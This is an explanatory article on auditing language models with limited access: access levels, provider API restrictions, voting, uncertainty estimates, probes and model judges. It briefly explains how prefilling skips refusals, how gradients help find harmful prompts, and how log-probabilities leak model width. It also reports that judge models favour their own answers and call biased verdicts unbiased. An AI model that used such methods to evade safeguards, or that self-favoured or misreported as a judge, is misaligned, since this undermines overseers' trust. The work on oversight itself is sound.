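# Overseeing and Auditing AI Models Without Access to Their Internals

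## What an outsider can see of a model and what is withheld

A language model is a computer program that reads text and writes a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. The company that trains the model has access to its weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and to every intermediate result the program computes as it runs. Most people who have to judge the model have access to neither. A hospital choosing a chatbot, an academic measuring bias, and an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities before a release usually send the model text through the company's interface and read what comes back.

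Black-box access means being able only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some further signal or control, such as the model's probabilities for each word. White-box access is full access to the model's internals, which are its weights and the activations and gradients computed from them (all explained below). These terms come from security and software testing. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) applied them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* and observed that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly looked at inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators were still often restricted to black-box access.

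### One query, step by step

Suppose an auditor types "The capital of Australia is". Before the model receives the text, the provider's software may add a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) in front of it and check it with a safety classifier, a separate program that blocks forbidden requests. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

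The model turns every token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the weights to recalculate the lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the activations. After the last layer the model multiplies the final list by one more table of weights and obtains a score for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

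$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If the only tokens are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at a temperature of 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 2. The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, so at temperature 1 the three values are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Each is the token's logit minus the same constant, 5.14, which matters later for what log-probabilities reveal.

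The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next token. Many current models write a chain of thought before the answer, and the provider can hide or summarise this reasoning text. A second classifier may check the answer before it is returned. An auditor who sees only the final text reads "Canberra" and cannot tell from this answer that "Sydney" had more than a one-in-nine chance of being drawn.

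### From text alone to the weights

An outsider who sees only text can still estimate those probabilities by querying the model repeatedly, but rare behaviours require many queries. If a model does something once in a thousand answers on average, a thousand queries will miss it entirely about 37% of the time (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Charnock and colleagues point out that rate limits on a public interface can also stop an evaluator from collecting enough answers for a statistically meaningful result.

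The chain of thought is text output, so reading it still counts as black-box access when the provider shows it. It helps an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is declining to do it. A later section covers what it reveals about behaviour under test. A summary of the chain of thought is weaker evidence, because an evaluator who sees only the summary cannot check what it leaves out.

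Two more controls affect how the reply unfolds. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. This works because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including reply text that someone else wrote. Sampling controls set the temperature or limit the choice to the most likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of these tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With the temperature near zero, the model almost always produces its most likely token, which makes a test easier to repeat.

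Log-probabilities let an auditor avoid much of the repeated sampling. In the example above, a single query shows the auditor that Melbourne has a probability of 1.6%, whereas sampling would take about sixty queries on average to produce the word once. For a longer answer, the auditor adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Log-probabilities belong with grey-box access because they give information beyond the text, though some papers count them as black-box access since ordinary interfaces have offered them. They save less work when a model reasons before answering, because a log-probability read after one chain of thought is the probability of the answer given that chain, and another run may produce a different chain. Averaging over chains again requires repeated sampling.

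Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new examples. Through an interface, an outsider uploads the examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the outsider can query the altered copy without holding its weights. An auditor can use this to find out whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. Papers classify this access differently. Casper and colleagues class the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and reserve the white-box label for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. "Grey-box" results from two papers may therefore involve different kinds of access.

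An evaluator with access to a model's activations can also use probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect a property such as deception. To build one, the evaluator runs the model on many statements already labelled honest or deceptive, records the activations $a$ at some layer, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot a + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. The same formula then scores new text. Steering means changing the activations as the model runs in order to change its behaviour, typically by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, $a' = a + \alpha v$. A common choice for $v$ is the average activation on one set of examples minus the average on a contrasting set. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives caution and fairness as examples of what such vectors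 can promote.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a property, but not whether that information affects the answer. Steering can test for that effect, because the evaluator changes the activations and checks whether the answer changes.

Gradients measure how much a chosen output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Someone searching for a harmful prompt can use them to see which change to the input will help most at each step, and so rely less on trial and error.

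Someone who holds the weights can do all of this on their own computers, without filters, rate limits or a provider logging the queries. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights for download. For closed models, Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights.

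None of these levels includes information about how the developer built the model. Casper and colleagues call access to such information outside-the-box access, and it covers the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and findings of internal tests. This information can settle questions that querying the model leaves ambiguous. For example, if a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an evaluator who has read the system prompt can tell whether an instruction in it was the cause.

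### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator needs information about the model and time, as well as sufficiently deep access to the model itself. They were responding to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. They propose three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, and match each to a standard named in the code.

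| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a version without harmlessness training; raw chain of thought; safety classifiers switched on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and classifier responses | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, and direct access to the classifiers |
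| Information | System prompt; topics included in and excluded from the training data; statements about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | AL1 plus tool configurations, sampling settings and a description of internal test methods | AL2 plus a breakdown of the datasets, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
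| Standard in the EU code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the result. A company can mix levels across the three dimensions. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation, since an evaluator with log-probabilities needs fewer samples to reach the same precision. This substitution has limits, because a backdoor (a hidden trigger that activates planted behaviour) is still very hard to find through queries alone, even with the full training dataset.

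The scheme is not entirely consistent. The paper describes AL1 evaluators as having too little time to design their own tests and AL2 evaluators as having more, yet it sets the same minimum of 20 business days for both. AL1 is supposed to provide minimal information, but it includes performance figures for the safety filters, which the paper elsewhere classes as substantial. In practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, less than the minimum for even the lowest level. At the other end of the scale, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

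AL1, the table's first column, counts as black-box access, but it includes the raw chain of thought, a version of the model without its harmlessness training, and the ability to turn the filters on or off. An ordinary customer has none of these.

### What the commercial interfaces expose in late 2026

Customers of the three largest American providers now have less access to the models than they did a year or two ago. OpenAI's strongest models no longer return log-probabilities. The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra as supporting neither log-probabilities nor custom temperature and top-p values. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* applies the same restrictions to the rest of the GPT-6 family whenever reasoning is on. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so an auditor can apparently still get log-probabilities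 from those three, but only when they answer without reasoning first. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

Google stopped returning log-probabilities between model generations. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on the company's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the newer models did not, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that the interface was working as intended and that log-probabilities are "no longer returned for 3.X models". The baseline settings for Claude Fable 5.2 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* include no option for log-probabilities.

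Some recent Anthropic and Google models do not support prefilling. In 2025 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still promoted it as a "unique ability" of Claude, useful for skipping preambles and forcing a format. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's notice to developers whose code had broken. On Claude Fable 5.2 a prefilled reply produces an error, and Anthropic advises customers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. Gemini 3.6 Flash rejects requests that end in a model turn, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists prefilled turns as unsupported.

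Providers are also withdrawing sampling controls, in ways that can mislead an auditor. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error for some values of temperature, top-p and top-k. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts a custom temperature but ignores it, according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. An auditor who sets that model's temperature to zero and gets varying answers could easily mistake ordinary sampling variation for a fault in the model.

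Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw chain of thought. Anthropic never returns it for Claude Fable 5 but supplies readable summaries on request. OpenAI also offers summaries, and Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of its guide to the feature, shows developers how to receive summaries as the model generates them. Claude Fable 5.2's interface returns the reasoning in sealed blocks that the customer passes back unchanged on later turns. If the customer edits an earlier message and then sends the blocks back, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the interface drop the affected blocks. An auditor therefore cannot change one detail of a conversation and replay it with the later reasoning intact.

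The providers differ in how much fine-tuning they allow. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new users on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also closed the service to customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, though models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. According to its June 2026 documentation, Google still offered tuning of some Gemini models, both on examples of good answers and on preferences between answers.

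### Why providers hold these things back

The OpenAI changelog entry, the reply on Google's forum and Anthropic's note on prefilling all announce a restriction without giving a reason. Outsiders have to infer the motives, and some are easier to support than others.

The best documented risk is leakage of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues, citing a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and others, warn that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. The leak comes from the last step of the calculation. Suppose the final list of activations has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Every list of 100,000 logits is then a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of the last table of weights. An outsider who recovers enough complete lists from different queries can count how many are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the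 others. The count stops rising at 4,096, which reveals the model's internal width without access to its activations. Log-probabilities work nearly as well as logits, because the two differ only by one constant per query, which raises the count by at most one.

Developers probably also withhold information to prevent copying. Anyone who collects a model's answers in bulk can train a second model to imitate them. Log-probabilities make this more efficient because the second model can learn from the whole distribution over possible next words, not just the word that was sampled. Raw reasoning also helps because it shows the intermediate steps. Some of Anthropic's measures fit this motive. Claude Fable 5.2 has a refusal category named "reasoning_extraction", and its sealed reasoning blocks work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. This evidence is circumstantial, and the same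 measures would also hinder people who study the reasoning to get around safeguards.

Misuse is probably one reason prefilling is withheld, since a reply that already begins with agreement skips the point at which the model would normally refuse. Fine-tuning may also be withheld for commercial reasons. Tessl, a software company, suggests that stronger general models have reduced the need for it. OpenAI's notice gives dates but no explanation.

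Each of these reasons concerns an interface open to any paying customer. A provider can agree to different terms with a named auditor under contract, and some have. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how the safeguards worked.

### Running a method and training on its result

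Research papers on oversight often present a procedure together with a scheme for training the model on its results. This makes the procedure look unusable to anyone without the weights, though frequently only the training requires access to the model's internals.

The simplest method in the sections that follow is to ask a model the same question forty times and keep the most common answer. This requires only text access. Training the model on the winning answers, so that it gives them at the first attempt, requires either the weights or a fine-tuning interface. From January 2027, OpenAI customers will still be able to do the voting but will have no self-serve way to do the training. Text access is also enough to have one model grade another's work or two models argue in front of a judge, but not to train a model on the results.

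A probe, by contrast, cannot run without activations, but its user can benefit from it without training the underlying model, by withholding the answers the probe flags.

The access an outsider needs also depends on the kind of training. If a method produces a set of good answers, an interface that accepts example answers is enough. A method that needs its own loss function requires the access that Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. An outsider can also train a different model, such as an open-weight judge, on transcripts from the closed one. This requires only text, but the provider may find it hard to distinguish from copying.

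Fine-tuning is sometimes part of an audit method. Casper and colleagues, for example, recommend it as a way to search for dormant harmful capabilities. The auditor uses the altered copy only for the test and can discard it afterward. If the fine-tuning interface is closed, the auditor cannot use this method.

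## Choosing an answer by voting

Because a model samples its words at random, it may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Voting over several answers makes use of this variation and needs only text access. Its main limit is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement gives an auditor only limited evidence that an answer is right.

### Collecting and counting the votes

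In the simplest version, the user sends one model the same question several times in separate conversations. The user then compares only the final answers and chooses the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and others introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. In cross-model consensus, each vote comes from a different model, which answers once without seeing the other answers. Later sections cover methods in which models grade or debate one another's answers.

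Before counting votes, the user has to decide which answers to treat as the same. Suppose ten replies to a probability question give 2/3 four times, 1/2 three times, 0.5 twice and 3/4 once. A program that compares the replies as text picks 2/3, with four votes, while one that compares their values picks 1/2, with five. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) matched mathematical answers by value and multiple-choice answers by letter, and treated two computer programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of inputs.

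Sentences are harder to match. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted two answers as the same if each logically implied the other. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough. They had to choose a separate similarity cut-off for each dataset.

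An odd number of voters prevents ties when there are two possible answers, but not when there are three or more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) polled nine models on questions with three possible labels and had ties on up to 1.1% of the questions. Kohli broke these ties with a fixed formula so that a rerun would give the same result. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) broke ties at random.

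### What nine voters are worth

Suppose nine voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that if voters are independent and right more than half the time, the majority's error rate shrinks at least exponentially as the panel grows. If they are right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only more votes than any other answer, not a majority.

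Real voters share some of their errors. Let $r$ be the correlation between two voters' errors, with each error recorded as 1 and each right answer as 0. The average of $n$ such votes is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With nine voters and a correlation of 0.4, the effective number of independent voters is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. Adding voters cannot raise it above 1/0.4, or 2.5. Two independent voters who toss a coin when they disagree are right 70% of the time, the same as one voter alone, and three are right 78% of the time.

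Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how much error remains however many voters there are. In their model, voter $i$ is right when

$$\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i \le \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $W$ is a random influence on all the voters, such as a misleading phrase in the question, and $\varepsilon_i$ is one that affects only voter $i$. Both follow a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative probability function is $\Phi$. The voter's accuracy is $p$, and $\rho$ sets how much of the variation the voters share. As the panel grows, the private influences cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ alone exceeds the threshold, which happens with probability

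$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

For voters who are right 70% of the time, an error correlation of 0.4 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.6. The formula then implies that an infinite panel would reduce the error rate only from 30% to 25%. Aksu proves a related result without assuming normal distributions, showing that a floor on the error rate remains exactly when a shared cause of error can push the voters' accuracy below chance.

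Repeated sampling of one model runs into this limit quickly. More samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. Voting finds the right answer if the model gives it 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones. But if the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more samples make that wrong answer more certain to win.

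### Polls of real models

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns.

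The best single model scored 71.8%. The panel led it by two questions, fewer than the eleven that ended in ties. On two similar datasets the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best model, so a user without them would not know which one to pick.

Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation only a little. The correlation averaged 0.389 across families and about 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Asking the models to reason first raised the average to 0.456. More elaborate ways of combining the votes also helped little, and the best stable method closed 11% of the gap to independent voting. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed,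 the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. Four models beat the majority vote, which scored 0.843. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905 and the weakest scored 0.577, so giving every model an equal vote reduced the influence of the strong ones. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

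At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" the answers and voting fails to extract them, because 15 random guesses among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Still, a minority is sometimes right for good reasons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, recovered many such answers by having a model compare the competing lines of reasoning.

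Liu's results, from July 2026, are more favourable to voting. One model, Qwen3-235B, produced twelve candidate solutions to each problem. Four models from different families, including Qwen, then each solved the problem once, and their most common answer determined which candidate to keep. Liu compared this method with self-consistency and with four reward models, which are networks trained to score solutions.

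| Method of choosing | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | GPQA (198 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Four reward models, range | 92.8–95.6% | 33.3–56.7% | 26.8–32.3% |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

MATH-500 and AIME are competition mathematics, and GPQA is graduate-level science on which random guessing would score 25%. Consensus came first or tied for first on all three, but its lead over the best reward model was within chance variation on MATH-500 and GPQA, and its 20-point lead over self-consistency on AIME was a difference of only six problems. Liu did rule out stronger models in the panel as the only reason consensus won. With accuracy and panel size held equal, distinct models still beat one resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024.

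These findings are compatible with those of Kohli and Manrique and colleagues. Liu mainly compared voting with other ways of selecting one model's answers, not with the best member of the panel, and acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. Voting also works better on mathematics problems, which have countless possible wrong answers, than on questions with only a few options, where models that make mistakes are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Liu's panel was never unanimous on a wrong answer to an AIME problem, but it was on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of general knowledge.

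Polling also takes more compute. A reward model reads each candidate once, while every panel member solves the whole problem. Liu reduced the compute by querying two models first and adding the other two only when the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy with an average of 2.2 calls per problem.

### How many votes to require

A yes-or-no decision sometimes calls for a voting threshold other than a simple majority. If a panel is screening code and a missed bug is far worse than a false alarm, it makes sense to require more than a simple majority for approval. Li and Hai tested this with 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, code and common misconceptions. They estimated error rates and correlations on half the items, chose the threshold that minimised the expected loss, and measured the result on the other half.

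The chosen thresholds reduced the average cost by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of that reduction came from accounting for the costs and individual error rates, even under the false assumption that errors were independent. The rest came from modelling the correlations. An auditor can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations, but needs a set of items with known answers.

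In the same votes, resampling one model added little. Repeated runs had a median shared-error value $\rho$ of 1.00, and a majority vote of three runs barely reduced the cost. Open-weight models from different families averaged a $\rho$ of about 0.6. Liu used a different measure of correlation and found a smaller contrast, with 0.68 within one model and 0.47 across families.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

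An auditor can also use the votes to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Even when the vote is close, the majority may well be right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time and split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 0.845.

A unanimous vote can be less reassuring than it looks, because the votes are the same whether the whole panel is right or wrong. Nine independent voters with 70% accuracy would all agree only about 4% of the time. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 31.9% of the items, partly because some items were easy. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent voters.

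Other estimates of confidence need different access and cost different amounts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) and the guide to a software toolkit by Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), *UQLM*, between them cover the main options:

- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model for a number along with its answer. This needs only text and adds almost no cost.
- **Agreement among samples.** This also needs only text, but $k$ samples cost $k$ times as much as one.
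- **Token probabilities.** These need log-probabilities and come with a single answer. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True", which takes one extra query.
- **Probes.** These need activations but, once trained, add little cost per answer.

Researchers usually compare such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC tests only the ranking, so a model that assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time may still rank its answers well.

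Del and colleagues compared the two text-only methods on three open-weight reasoning models and 17 tasks. They measured agreement as the share of samples that gave the winning answer. To combine the methods, they averaged that share with the model's mean stated confidence in that answer.

| AUROC | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
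| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Two samples with both signals did better on average than eight samples with either one. Using two samples with both signals is probably the best use of a small budget for an outsider with text access. However, the largest of the three models had only about 30 billion parameters.

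When answers are whole sentences, a common measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Sebastian Farquhar and others developed in papers of 2023 and 2024. The user groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$SE = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. If six of ten answers say Canberra and four say Sydney, the entropy is 0.67. If all ten say Sydney, it is zero, the same as if all ten had said Canberra.

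Pawar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with token probabilities on seven datasets and four models, usually with ten samples per question. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, while a score computed from the same samples' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81, even though the interface returned only one candidate per token. The ranking of methods varied by model and dataset, and on every dataset the leading method's uncertainty range overlapped with that of at least one other method. Log-probabilities can therefore add useful information where a provider still returns them.

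Activations add little on ordinary questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared P(True) with a simple classifier of activations on Qwen2-7B. On three standard question sets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the classifier scored 0.91 to 0.97.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Measures of agreement rely on a model varying its guesses when it does not know the answer. But a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it, so its samples will agree as closely as if it were right. Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made no fewer of these repeated errors, although they made far fewer errors that varied between samples.

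Pawar and colleagues found that all samples fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the questions the models answered wrongly, depending on the dataset. Some of this reflects crude matching. The 99% result came from summaries of financial texts, where a wrong figure or name may hardly change the embedding. On that dataset, a measure that kept the small differences between answers instead of sorting them into groups raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.49 to 0.75.

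To find out whether internals help, Tan and colleagues separated consistent errors from varying ones. They called an error consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's original answer. They then tested how well each method distinguished right answers from each kind of error separately. The table averages their results over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of factual questions.

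| Method | Access to the model | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Grey-box | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | Grey-box | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | Black-box | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | White-box | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | White-box | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same-set probe plus a probe on a second model | White-box | 0.94 | 0.86 |

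Semantic entropy falls below 0.5 on consistent errors because these errors, by definition, involve almost no disagreement, while some correct answers do vary. The probes also lose accuracy on consistent errors, but they remain much more accurate than the other methods. Access to internals therefore helps much more here than on varying errors, where semantic entropy nearly matches the probes.

Cho and colleagues found an even larger gap on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across four models, P(True), token entropy and semantic entropy scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and probes between 0.80 and 0.94. This evidence is less direct because the researchers gave the models prewritten right and wrong answers instead of testing the models' own answers. The probes depended heavily on their training data. When trained on TruthfulQA alone, they scored only 0.39 to 0.66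 on other question sets. Training on several sets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five models trained to follow instructions.

An outsider can recover some of this advantage by using a second model. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Asking another model would therefore expose many such errors, at least on factual questions without a fixed list of options.

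The second model can also supply the activations. Tan and colleagues gave answers written by Qwen2.5-7B to other models and trained probes on those models' activations. On consistent errors in one question set, a probe on Qwen's own activations scored 0.83. A probe on Llama 3.1-70B scored 0.87 without using Qwen's internals, and one on the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B scored 0.81. An auditor could do the same for a closed model by running its answers through an open-weight model, but would need a set of its answers already marked right or wrong. Tan and colleagues did not test this on a closed model.

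## Grading answers with another model

Voting works when answers can be reduced to a number or a letter that a program can compare. It cannot determine which of two summaries is better, or whether a long reply followed its instructions. For these questions, an overseer can give the answers to a second model, the judge, and ask for a score or a preference. This requires only text access to both models. Token probabilities and activations can make the grading more precise, but they must come from the judge, not the model that wrote the answers.

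### What the judge receives and returns

A judging prompt usually contains the question, the answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what each score means. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each answer in a separate prompt. In pairwise scoring, it rates two answers in the same prompt, and in pairwise ranking, it only names the better one. Software then extracts the verdict, typically by looking for a number or letter in a fixed place in the judge's reply.

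What the overseer puts in the judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the passages did not give the cost. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three runs. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

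Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold on a set of claims with known errors. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of sound claims left alone, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Supplying only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall, so judges do not need to see all of a long document. A reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article.

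Single scores are easy to collect but crude. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. For the most consistent judges, 70–80% of ratings matched the most common one, compared with only 40–50% for the least consistent. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B gave the answer GPT-4 preferred a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%.

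Comparing answers in pairs forces the judge to make finer distinctions than scoring each one separately, but it takes more calls. Scoring ten answers takes ten calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes ninety. Scores and pairwise choices can also conflict. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that they did in 23.3% of cases, including those where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Some pairwise choices were also circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

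### Biases and the text-only remedies

Judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented 500 pairs of answers in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict both times on 87.4% of them, Gemma 4 26B on 83.7% and gpt-oss-120b on 80.0%. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and record a tie when the verdict changes, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This prevents position from deciding the winner, but it also discards any preference the judge had on those pairs.

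Yin and colleagues also tested two remedies that change only the prompts. They warned the judge about a named bias before it graded, or asked it to critique its verdict for that bias and then reconsider. Self-critique raised Opus's consistency across orders to 91.8% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's to 78.2%, so it does not replace swapping the order of the answers.

Self-critique did work well against the preference for long answers. When the wrong answer was longer, Gemma's accuracy was 76.4% with neither intervention, 91.6% after self-critique and 75.4% after a warning. The warning worked better against fabricated citations. Opus chose the correct answer over a wrong one with invented references 78.8% of the time with neither intervention, 84.4% after self-critique and 90.6% after a warning. The judge's critiques often identified a citation as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased.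 The researchers scored these tests only on doctored answers, so some of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes.

Judges also favour their own answers, and this bias is harder to measure, since a strong model may rank its answers highly because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model judging its own answers against those of a much weaker model could correctly prefer its own every time. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) dealt with this by having eight models rank the same eight answers to medical questions. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Even judges whose answers ranked near the bottom favoured their own.

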